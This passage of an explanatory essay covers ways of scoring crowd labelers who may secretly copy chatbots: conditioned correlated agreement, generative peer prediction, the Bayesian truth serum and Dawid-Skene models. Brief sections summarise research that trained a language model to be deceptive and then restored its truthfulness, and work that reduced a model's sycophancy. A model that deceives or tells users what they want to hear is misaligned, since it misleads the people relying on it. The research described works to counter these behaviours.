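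The likely reason is that GPT-4's choices resembled people's. Before conditioning, GPT-4's choices were more strongly related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Someone who copied GPT-4 therefore scored very well under any method that rewards similarity to other labelers. The weaker models' choices stood out, so simpler methods could catch them. If this explanation is right, conditioning matters most when labelers copy a model that imitates people well, and current models presumably imitate people better than GPT-4 did.

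GPT-4 on preferences is also the case where the weaker assumption failed, yet the score still detected cheaters there. The two results are compatible because the test crowd contained at most 20% copiers, whose peers were mostly honest. In the example of the inconsistent chatbot, if 20% of the crowd copied, honest labelers would average 0.07 and copiers 0.04. Copiers would score as well as honest labelers only once half the crowd copied. The experiment therefore supports using the score to screen a mostly honest crowd, but it doesn't show that paying people by the score would keep a crowd honest.

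An AUC of 0.85 would still lead to many false accusations. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejected 10% of honest labelers would catch about 57% of cheaters. If one labeler in ten cheated, about 61% of the people rejected would be honest. Zhang and colleagues found that some people in the original data scored below the average cheater, and suggest that these people may have received unusually hard items or been cheating themselves.

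On the three questions about social media comments, the conditioned score was best or tied for best in 13 of the 15 combinations of question and model. Its main advantage was consistency. Across both datasets, its average AUC never fell below 0.78, while every alternative dropped to 0.68 or lower at least once. One alternative counted how often a labeler agreed with a peer on an answer that differed from Z. It worked well for some crowds but poorly when there were few copiers, and in one case its average AUC was 0.47.

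The requester doesn't need model labels for every item. With 15% of the crowd copying a model, labeling half of the items was enough for the conditioned score to beat ordinary correlated agreement in every combination except GPT-3.5 on hatefulness. Where human and model labels differed clearly, 20% could be enough. Model labels cost so little that the finding matters mainly to a requester who can't send every item to an outside model.

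The simulated copiers were an easier test than real people would be. They copied every answer, never combined it with their own opinion and didn't react to how the requester scored them. The models were also old or small, and none is close to today's best. A current model would probably predict human preferences better, which reduces the reward for honesty, but it might also answer more consistently, which reduces the reward for copying. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

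### When the requester doesn't know which chatbot people use

Everything so far assumes that labelers consult the same model as the requester. Suppose instead that the requester conditions on one chatbot while a labeler copies another, and that both are right 80% of the time with independent errors. The copier would earn 0.096 even if every peer were honest, compared with 0.08 for honest work. If everybody copied the second chatbot, each would earn 0.435. Real chatbots share many errors, so the advantage would be smaller, but the table of scores for honesty and copying no longer applies.

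Zhang and colleagues propose labeling the items with every plausible model, computing a separate score conditioned on each model's labels, and keeping the lowest. An honest labeler should do reasonably well on every score, while a copier should do badly on at least one. They tested this with cheaters who each picked one of two models at random, and again found the method the most dependable of those they compared. But the requester in that test had labels from both models.

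A labeler who knows the list could choose a chatbot that isn't on it, or use unusual instructions that change the answers. Adding models to the list makes this harder, but it also gives each honest labeler more chances to score low by bad luck.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem would be less serious if every cheater used a different model, because their answers would be less alike and ordinary methods could flag them as outliers. This is reassuring only if the models' answers differ from one another more than people's answers do. When the models give very similar answers, their users still raise one another's scores.

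### No test yet on people who delegate

No published trial appears to have paid real labelers according to conditioned correlated agreement while they were free to consult a chatbot in secret. The closest evidence comes from the writing experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. Half of the 600 participants had to use an AI assistant at least once, and the other half wrote alone. Some could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and others for technical quality.

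Among people who had the assistant, those paid for originality copied less AI text word for word into their work, but they still used the AI. Their product pitches were more varied than those of people paid for quality, though less varied than pitches written without AI. The smaller study, which used short stories, found a difference in variety in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

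Originality pay resembles the conditioned rule in that text anyone could get from the assistant earns little. But it rewards people for differing from others, while the conditioned rule rewards them for agreeing with others where the model does not. Participants also had to use the AI, and did so openly. The experiment gives some reason to think that people rely less on a model's output when it earns them less, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a score they can't easily predict.

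### Scoring written feedback

Correlated agreement requires a short list of possible answers. Two written critiques are almost never identical, so a requester can't count how often they match. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) returns to the original peer prediction rule of Miller and colleagues, which turns one person's report into a forecast of another's. The rule's major drawback was that somebody had to know how the reports were related, but for text, a language model can supply the forecast.

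A language model generates text by giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. The generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) puts one reviewer's text into the model's prompt and computes the probability of a second reviewer's text:

score = log P(peer's review | reviewer's own review)

A second version, the generative synopsis peer prediction mechanism (GSPPM), adds a synopsis, such as the abstract of the paper under review, to the prompt. The forecast then already includes anything a lazy reviewer could have taken from the abstract, so that information earns no credit.

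Suppose the peer's review complains that the experiments used only small datasets. The model gives this complaint a probability of 2% if the prompt contains neither a review nor an abstract, 4% if it contains the abstract or a review that merely paraphrases it, and 20% if it contains a review that discusses the datasets. Under GPPM, the paraphrase raises the score by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 4/2) and the detailed review raises it by 2.30. Under GSPPM, the probability starts at 4% because the prompt already contains the abstract, so the paraphrase adds nothing and the detailed review adds 1.61. GSPPM therefore removes the reward for the paraphrase but keeps the detailed review's lead of 1.61.

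This method also uses conditioning, but on an abstract instead of Z. The approaches differ in what they assume about shortcuts. Lu and colleagues' theory assumes that a superficial reading yields part of what a careful reading would, while Zhang and colleagues allow a chatbot's answer to contain something that careful thought would not, such as the chatbot's own bias.

If the model's forecasts are accurate enough, careful and honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium under both of Lu and colleagues' rules. As with Miller and colleagues' rule, the requester has to scale up the payments to cover the reviewers' effort, which also increases the effect of bad forecasts. If each point is worth $20, an error of half a point could let a reviewer gain as much as $10 by being dishonest.

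Lu and colleagues computed the scores in two ways. The first used word probabilities from Llama 2, an open-weight model, after another model had rewritten the reviews in a uniform style and removed summaries of the paper. The rewriting was meant to stop reviewers from earning points for similar phrasing. The second was for models whose word probabilities aren't available. GPT-4 split the peer's review into separate judgments and rated how strongly the first review supported or contradicted each one, from −3 to 3. Lu and colleagues used these ratings as rough substitutes for gains in log probability.

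### Results on paper and restaurant reviews

The tests used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted in 2020 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Lu and colleagues picked pairs of reviews of the same paper or restaurant and scored one review against the other. They then replaced the scored review with a review of something else, or deleted every second sentence or every second judgment from it, and scored the result. Average GPPM scores fell in every case, although the method detected missing judgments poorly on Yelp when it used Llama 2's word probabilities.

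For the ICLR papers, they also replaced the human review with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote after receiving the paper. They did this for 500 pairs of reviews.

| Rule | Model that wrote the replacement | Average fall in score | Standard deviation of the change | Approximate chance that the human review scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| GPPM | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
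| GSPPM | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GSPPM | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The percentages assume that the changes follow a bell curve, which Lu and colleagues found to be roughly true. Human reviews scored highest on average, GPT-4's came next and GPT-3.5's last. Adding the abstract made the difference between people and GPT-4 much clearer. (The team didn't try GSPPM on Yelp, where the data included no suitable description of each restaurant.)

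The averages are statistically reliable, but a single score is weak evidence of whether a person wrote the review. Under GSPPM, a human review scored higher than its GPT-4 replacement only about 64% of the time. To be 95% sure of ranking a human reviewer above GPT-4, a requester would need to average scores over about 20 reviews from each under GSPPM, or about 135 under GPPM. Under both rules, the gap between human and model-written reviews was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, so reviews by a still better model might be harder to distinguish from human ones.

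In every one of these tests, a person wrote the peer's review. The experiments, like the equilibrium result, therefore cover a lone delegator among honest reviewers, not the case where both reviewers submit chatbot reviews. Two chatbot reviews could make the same points and so predict each other very well. Accounting for the abstract removes only the overlap that comes from it.

Zhang and colleagues later tried conditioning on a complete review by a language model, which should remove more. GPT-4 scored each review on 19 topics, such as clarity or novelty, giving 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 if the review didn't mention the topic. The researchers then subtracted the part of each review's scores that pointed in the same direction as the scores of the requester's model-written review, and measured how similar the remainders were.

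Suppose there are only three topics, and the model's review praises clarity and novelty but omits the experiments, so its numbers are (1, 1, 0). One person agrees with the praise but criticises the experiments, which gives (1, 1, −1). Another praises clarity, omits novelty and criticises the experiments, which gives (1, 0, −1). These two people's reviews have a similarity of 0.82 both before and after the subtraction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A delegator who submits (1, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.50 to the second person's review before the subtraction, but the subtraction reduces the delegator's review to (0, 0, 0).

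This design compares judgments and ignores style, so a reviewer who used a chatbot only to improve the wording of their own opinion should lose little. In tests on reviews of 500 ICLR 2024 submissions, again with simulated cheaters, subtracting the model's review identified cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. Zhang and colleagues call the method a heuristic because their proofs don't cover it, and they think a better choice of topics could improve it considerably.

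Another approach uses texts of known high quality to decide how to reduce a review to a few comparable scores. Lu and colleagues cite independent research by Wu and Hartline (2024) that does this. As with golden questions, a requester would need some trusted reviews to begin with.

### Using the scores to train models

The same kind of score can evaluate language models instead of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer a question and scored each answer by how much it helped a separate model, the "expert", predict the other answers:

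score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

For training, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question as preference data, so no person had to say which was better. They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be deceptive. The model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

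The usual alternative is to have a model judge the answers directly. Small judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. The peer prediction score became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the evaluated models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A weak expert can detect that one answer makes the others easier to predict, even though it can't identify the right answer.

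Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. A second theorem allows their prior beliefs to differ, provided that there are many models and experts. But both theorems assume each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. They don't cover models that share a shortcut or make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, a gap that chatbots also created in peer prediction for people.

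## The case for asking labelers to predict other people's answers: the Bayesian truth serum

Correlated agreement needs many similar items, and the conditioned version also needs a good guess at which chatbots labelers use. The Bayesian truth serum can score a single item without that guess. Drazen Prelec introduced it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) to reward honest answers to questions of opinion. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

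### How the score works

A respondent's score has two parts:

- information score = ln(actual share of the respondent's answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)
- prediction score = the sum, over all possible answers, of actual share × ln(share the respondent predicted / actual share)

The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the requester chooses. The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product, which gives low predictions more influence than an ordinary average would. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so respondents score best by stating the forecast they believe.

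Miller and colleagues' example of product reviews shows why honest answers earn more. A customer who liked a product expects 71% of the others to like it, while one who disliked it expects 54% to like it. Their predictions differ because each treats her own reaction as a small piece of evidence about the product, and so about how others will react. People who hold an opinion therefore tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

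The unhappy customer thinks most people liked the product, but she should still report a bad experience. She expects 46% of reports to be "bad". Other unhappy customers also predict 46%, but happy ones predict only 29%, so she expects "bad" to be more common than the average prediction. She also expects "good" to be less common than the average prediction, because she expects 54% of reports to be "good" while other customers predict either 54% or 71%. The table gives the expected information scores in a very large crowd of honest customers.

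| What the customer experienced | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| Bad | −0.19 | +0.15 |

Miller and colleagues' own rule also rewards honesty, but only if the website knows the percentages in advance. The serum uses the customers' predictions instead.

Prelec proved that answering and predicting honestly is an equilibrium if the crowd is large enough and its members have a common prior. A common prior means that they start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide and differ only in what they have experienced since.

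### What it offers a requester

The Bayesian truth serum suits preference labels well. It needs no answer key, so the requester can use it on close calls where careful people disagree. It also needs no pool of comparable items, so it could score a one-off comparison of two legal memos. For a choice between A and B, the labeler's only extra work is to estimate what percentage of other labelers will choose A.

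Labelers also cannot raise their combined pay by all giving the same answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that if α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero whatever they report. A requester who adds a fixed base payment therefore knows the total bill in advance.

The predictions can also help the requester choose the final label. Prelec and colleagues later proposed picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that beats its predicted share by the most. Lu and colleagues describe a well-known test question, which asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a big, famous city. Those who know it isn't the capital also expect many others to get it wrong. If 60% say yes but people on average predicted 75%, then "no" gets 40% against a predicted 25%, so the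 rule correctly picks "no". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts this rule to combine the answers of several language models.

The serum doesn't suit written critiques, because nobody can state the probability of every critique another labeler might write. Lu and colleagues' scoring rules for text avoid the problem by having a language model make the forecast.

### Versions for small groups

Requesters rarely pay many people to compare the same two answers. The preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues used had four labelers per item. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the original serum can reward lying in groups this small, and that the requester can't tell how many labelers would be enough to prevent this, because the number depends on the labelers' prior.

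In their example, there is a 70% chance that 80% of people prefer A, and a 30% chance that only 10% do. Someone who prefers A expects 76% of others to prefer it too, while someone who prefers B expects 34% to prefer A. With three labelers, one who prefers A can expect a score of −0.45 for answering honestly and +0.30 for reporting B. The cause is that the formula for small groups adds an imaginary vote for each answer, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With so few real votes, A's measured share is never more than two-thirds, so A always looks less common than predicted.

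Their robust version works with three or more people, but only for questions with two answers. It scores a labeler as follows:

1. Take a second labeler's prediction of the share who will choose A, such as 34%.
2. Raise it if the first labeler chose A, and lower it if they chose B. The shift is as large as it can be without taking the prediction below 0% or above 100% in either direction. Here it is 34 points, which gives 68% or 0%.
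3. Treat the result, y, as a forecast of a third labeler's answer. It scores 2y − y² if that person chose A and 1 − y² if they chose B.
4. Score the first labeler's own prediction in the same way, and add the two scores.

Choosing A is evidence that A is popular, so an honest answer moves the second labeler's prediction in the right direction. In the same example, a labeler who prefers A can expect a score of 0.79 from the shifted forecast if they report A and 0.66 if they report B. Their own prediction adds another 0.82 on average. Scores always lie between 0 and 2, whereas under the original serum a prediction of 0% can lower a labeler's score without limit.

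Rating scales need a different rule. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) pay a labeler separately for an accurate prediction and for matching a peer. They divide the matching payment by the share the peer predicted for that rating, so a match earns more when the peer thought the rating was rare. Suppose a labeler rates a response "poor" and expects a peer to say "poor" with 30% probability, "fair" with 40% and "good" with 30%. People who say "poor" predict that 30% of others will say the same, while those who say "fair" predict 60% and those who say "good" predict 50%.

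| Rating reported | Chance of a match | Payment for a match | Expected matching payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 1 / 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 40% | 1 / 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Good | 30% | 1 / 0.5 | 0.60 |

The labeler does best by reporting "poor", even though "fair" is the most likely match. The rule depends on a condition they call self-predicting, under which people who hold an opinion assign a higher probability to a peer holding it than people with any other opinion do. They also prove that even under this condition, no rule that asks only for answers on a single item can always make honesty an equilibrium. Asking for predictions avoids that limit. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) later removed the need for the condition and extended the approach to some continuous measurements.

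### What labelers have to believe

All of these proofs assume that people start from the same beliefs, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points to public datasets in which respondents' prior beliefs often differ widely. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) rejects the assumption that people who make the same observation then hold the same beliefs, because no realistic setting seems to satisfy it. It proposes a related rule that asks for no predictions and pays people more for matching a peer on a rare answer. That rule still requires that people start from the same beliefs and that one observation can change those beliefs only by a limited amount.

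A labeler may know that their tastes are unusual. If they have learned that colleagues rarely share their liking for short answers, they won't treat that preference as evidence about others, so they lose the reason to expect it to be surprisingly common.

Even labelers with ordinary tastes have finer impressions than the available answers can express. A requester might ask whether a response is harmful and want "yes" only for serious harm. Labelers just above and just below that cut-off have almost the same beliefs about other people, so the payments may not make them switch answers where the requester wants. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, prove that for several payment rules, including Witkowski and Parkes's, only certain cut-offs are equilibria. Which ones depends on the labelers' information, so the requester has little control over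 what "yes" means.

### When some labelers copy a chatbot's answer

When labelers delegate, an answer's popularity no longer reliably reflects people's opinions. Suppose opinion on a comparison is evenly divided, but 40% of labelers copy a chatbot that chooses A. The other 60% split evenly, so A gets 70% of the labels. If everyone predicts an even split, choosing A scores ln(0.7 / 0.5) = +0.34 and choosing B scores ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51. Every copier scores 0.34, while honest labelers average −0.09 because half of them chose B. The copied labels alone would make the "surprisingly popular" rule pick A.

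If labelers expect the copying, this advantage disappears.

| Share everyone predicted for A | Score for choosing A, as all copiers do | Score for choosing B | Average for honest labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.34 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.13 | +0.41 | +0.14 |

At 70%, copied labels are as common as people predicted, so copiers earn nothing. If people overestimate how many others copy, copiers lose money. This is an advantage over ordinary correlated agreement, under which copiers gain from one another's labels no matter how many people know about the copying. But at 70% honest labelers also earn nothing, even though they have done more work.

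Labelers would also find the right prediction hard to make, because they would need to know the chatbot's choice on the item as well as the fact that 40% of colleagues use it. A labeler who thinks the chatbot equally likely to choose A or B expects A's share to be either 70% or 30%, and so predicts 50%. The copiers know the chatbot's choice, so they can predict 70%. If they do and everyone else predicts 50%, choosing A earns 0.20 and choosing B loses 0.31. The copiers' predictions are also exactly right, while the others lose 0.08 on theirs if α is 1.

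The serum therefore gives honest labelers a reason to consult the chatbot, even if only to improve their forecasts. The requester could show everybody the chatbot's choice before they predict, but it would have to collect and lock their own answers first. This would remove the copiers' advantage in forecasting, but it wouldn't make effort worthwhile.

### When the chatbot also supplies the forecast

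The reward for honesty depends on labelers being unsure how opinions are split. If they have no idea, their own preference is the best evidence they have, so it changes their forecast a lot. Their preference hardly changes the forecast when a chatbot has already given them a good one.

Language models can now forecast opinion polls about as well as a small survey. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. They asked 16 models to predict the results of 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. The models were as accurate as samples of 7 to 49 people on these questions, and of 6 to 23 people on 961 older survey questions.

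A labeler whose starting forecast carries as much weight as 49 people's answers should count their own opinion as the fiftieth. The next table shows how this affects the serum when the starting forecast is an even split and a very large crowd answers honestly. The last column assumes that forming an opinion takes effort the labeler values at 50 cents, that the labeler would otherwise guess, and that the labeler cares only about the information score.

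| What labelers know beforehand | A's predicted share, by those who prefer A and by those who prefer B | Gain from reporting one's real preference instead of the opposite | Bonus per point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every split is equally likely) | 67% and 33% | 0.77 | $1.30 |
| A forecast worth 23 people | 52% and 48% | 0.08 | $12 |
| A forecast worth 49 people | 51% and 49% | 0.04 | $25 |

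With the best forecast, honesty is still the best reply, but the gain is about a nineteenth of what it was, and a small error in the forecast can easily outweigh it. If the crowd divides 55 to 45 where everyone predicted 50 to 50, choosing the more popular answer earns 0.20 more than the other, and that difference is mostly luck from the labeler's point of view.

These figures come from questions about politics and society, and chatbots may be worse at predicting how labelers will divide over two chatbot answers. Their accuracy also varies by question. Bang and colleagues found that a tenth of the older survey questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. But forecasts improve when a model is given real results. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from the equivalent of 31 respondents to about 50 when the team showed it the results of half the questions.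 A labeler who learns how colleagues answered earlier items could likewise improve a chatbot's forecasts by showing it those answers.

Using different chatbots would not make labelers' forecasts much more varied. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. If labelers take their forecasts from chatbots but still answer for themselves, these shared errors have one benefit, which is that the serum rewards opinions that are more common among people than chatbots expect. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues' conditioned rule rewards.

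Some evidence suggests that a forecast is easier to delegate than a personal opinion. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models real people's demographic details and asked them to predict those people's survey answers. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well. But on questions about American social attitudes, none predicted individuals better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this baseline. A labeler's own view is therefore still worth collecting, but the serum gives the labeler little reward for it once a chatbot has supplied the forecast.

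### Surprises that a chatbot can foresee

A labeler could also ask the chatbot which answer will be more common than people think. If everyone had the same prior, a labeler's only evidence about this would be their own opinion. But real crowds often misjudge how common an opinion is, and in a predictable direction.

People's tendency to underestimate others' support for climate action is well documented. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey from 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to climate action, but people thought that only 43% were. If the serum used these figures, "willing" would score ln(0.69 / 0.43) = +0.47 and "unwilling" would score ln(0.31 / 0.57) = −0.61. An unwilling person who knew about the misjudgment would gain more than a point by lying.

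Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to estimate how willing people in each country thought others were. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was off by about 5 percentage points when given data that included the actual share of willing people, and by 7.6 points when given only the country's name. People misjudged the actual share by almost 29 points on average, so even the rougher estimates would usually be accurate enough to show which answer the serum would reward. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably worse with the full data.

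Preference labels could have the same weakness. If most labelers prefer the shorter answer but assume that others want the longer one, a labeler who knows this can choose the shorter answer every time without reading either.

### When everybody delegates

With α set to 1, the original serum pays labelers nothing on average, whether they are all fully honest or all copy the same chatbot and predict that everyone else will. Copying therefore leaves them better off, because it takes less effort.

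The robust versions do worse, because copying can pay more than honesty. Under Witkowski and Parkes's rule, labelers who all give the same answer and forecast that perfectly each earn the maximum of 2, while an honest labeler who prefers A expects 1.61 in their example. Under Radanovic and Faltings's 2013 rule, copiers earn 2 and the honest labeler who chose "poor" expects 1.67, if both payments are counted and predictions are scored as in their example. Witkowski and Parkes describe a variant with a fixed total budget, under which no other equilibrium pays more than honesty, but copying would still save work.

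Gao and colleagues prove that labelers can sometimes all gain by coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to obtain. Their proof covers the robust versions of the serum but leaves out the original, because the original guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many labelers.

### Scoring models instead of labelers

There appears to be no published trial of the serum with labelers who use language models. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train a language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to give the answer a user seems to want. They sampled a group of responses to each true-or-false question, had each response include a forecast of the group's answers, and used the serum's score as the training reward. The model went from changing 23% of its answers under pressure from a user to changing 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

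The improvement vanished when they dropped the prediction score. The Peer Truth Serum reduced sycophancy but the robust serum for two answers didn't, so they suggested that the reduction comes from the extra reward for rarer answers. Responses sampled from one model to one prompt come close to sharing a common prior because the same network produces them all, which isn't true of paid labelers with different backgrounds and different chatbots.

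## The case for correcting the labels afterwards: statistical models of annotators

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum work only if labelers respond to a scoring rule that most of them will never read. A requester can instead leave pay and rules unchanged, have several people label each item, and compare their labels to work out whose to trust. A latent-annotator model does this by estimating the unknown true labels and each labeler's reliability together, using only the collected labels.

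This approach works on data the requester has already bought. A labeler who is wrongly suspected still gets paid, because the only penalty is that their labels get less weight. Weighting also avoids a problem with ordinary filtering. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that dropping the labeler who agrees least with the rest always raises overall agreement. A requester who filters this way has no natural stopping point until one labeler remains.

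The main cost is collecting several labels per item, since five labels cost five times as much as one. The requester must also know which annotator gave each label, and many public datasets omit this.

### How the Dawid-Skene model works

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the original model for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their model gives every item a hidden true label and every labeler a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each possible true label. It also assumes that the labelers' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed.

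A confusion matrix can describe habits as well as accuracy. A labeler who leans towards the first answer shown, A, might choose it on 95% of items where A is better and 40% where B is better. An "A" from this person is weak evidence, with odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of A, while a "B" is strong evidence, with odds of 12 to 1 in favour of B.

If the requester knew the true labels, it could calculate the matrices by counting, and if it knew the matrices, it could calculate how probable each true label is. Expectation-maximization starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations:

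1. Estimate the labels. For each item, the probability that the true label is t is proportional to π(t) × the product, over the item's labelers, of C(t, the label they gave). Here π(t) is how common t is overall, and C is the labeler's confusion matrix.
2. Estimate the labelers. C(t, k) is the share of the labeler's items with true label t on which they answered k, where each item counts in proportion to its probability from the first step. The new π(t) is the average of those probabilities.

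In a simple example, three labelers each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 45 pairs. Labeler 1 disagrees with the other two on 13 pairs, and labelers 2 and 3 are each the odd one out on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that A and B are equally common and that each labeler has a single accuracy.

| Stage | Estimated accuracy of labeler 1 | Estimated accuracy of labelers 2 and 3 | Chance that labeler 1 is right when the other two disagree |
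|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one round | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After six rounds | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The final estimate favours labeler 1 over the other two combined because labeler 1 agrees with each of them on 66 pairs, while they agree with each other on only 58. The method takes many rounds to reach this estimate, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure".

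Three labelers give three pairwise rates of agreement, which are enough to work out their three accuracies, but two labelers give only one rate, which many combinations of accuracies could produce. When *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language-model classifiers, it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. Even with three labelers, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would fit the example as well as 90%, 70% and 70% if every true label were reversed, so the requester has to assume that most labelers do better than chance.

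### What later models add

In the original model, a labeler is equally reliable on easy and hard items with the same true label. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced in 2009, adds difficulty:

P(label is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

Here α is the labeler's skill and β is how easy the item is. A labeler with an α of zero is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer, so the model reverses their votes. On an item with β close to zero, everybody is guessing.

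In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. The ratio given in the paper is 25 good labelers to each poor one, but these error rates make sense only if the ratio was the reverse. In a test on photographs of smiles, with 20 labelers from Mechanical Turk, GLAD matched expert judgments on 78% of images, compared with 72% for a majority vote.

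In Hovy and colleagues' model, MACE, a hidden variable determines whether a labeler tries or spams on each item. A labeler who tries gives the true label, while one who spams draws an answer from a fixed personal distribution that ignores the item. On three Mechanical Turk datasets, MACE's trust scores correlated with labelers' real accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with others.

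MACE's spamming state describes coin flips and constant answers well, but a chatbot's answer depends on the item. On two-way comparisons, MACE would represent someone who copies an 80% accurate chatbot as a person who tries on 60% of items and guesses on the other 40%.

A requester can also estimate reliability while training a reward model. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, describe a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability θ for each labeler:

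P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r(A) − r(B))))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a labeler with a reliability θ of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, one with a θ of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and one with a θ of zero chooses it 50% of the time. During training, labels from a labeler with a θ of zero don't change the scores. This approach needs less overlap between labelers than Dawid-Skene because the reward model connects items that different people labeled. But if many labelers copy one chatbot, the reward model will learn the chatbot's preferences, and the copiers will have the highest estimated reliability.

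Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent test on preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The team fitted the Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels (A, B and tie) to two datasets. One, which Zhang and colleagues also used, has 10,461 comparisons labeled by 227 people. Huang's team then trained language models directly on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers agreed. With five equally reliable labelers, a unanimous comparison would count about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split.

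For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the win rate on one benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On a conversational benchmark that corrects for answer length, it rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, but most of that gain disappeared when the team counted all votes equally again. Results for a second model were mixed. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so part of the benefit may come from discarding close calls.

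Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so they can't show whether the method brought the trained models closer to human preferences. If some labelers had copied a chatbot, giving their labels extra weight might even have improved the scores.

Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether such a preference always exists, since people sometimes answer without having one. This kind of model also gives a low reliability score to a labeler with a sincere minority taste, because its only evidence of reliability is agreement with other labelers.

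### When three of five labelers copy the same chatbot

The models from Dawid-Skene to MACE assume that labelers make their mistakes independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models violate this assumption, and human labelers who delegate to them violate it too.

Suppose five people label every item, and three of them copy the same chatbot, which is right on 80% of items. The other two are honest, and each is right on 75%, with independent errors. The copiers always outvote the honest pair, so the majority vote is the chatbot's answer. Measured against that vote, the copiers appear 100% accurate, while each honest labeler appears 65% accurate, because that is how often they agree with the chatbot (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25).

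Further rounds don't correct this. Once the statistical model estimates that the copiers are never wrong, it takes their answer as the true label, and so it produces the same estimate in the next round.

The error matters most on the 16% of items where both honest labelers disagree with the chatbot. The chatbot is right and both people are wrong on 5% of all items (0.8 × 0.25²), while the chatbot is wrong and both people are right on 11.25% (0.2 × 0.75²). The honest pair is therefore right on about 69% of the items where they both disagree with the chatbot, but the fitted model always outputs the copiers' answer. Overall, the model is right on 80% of items, the same as the chatbot alone, so the two honest labels the requester paid for add nothing. A model that accounted for the copying would be right on 86%.

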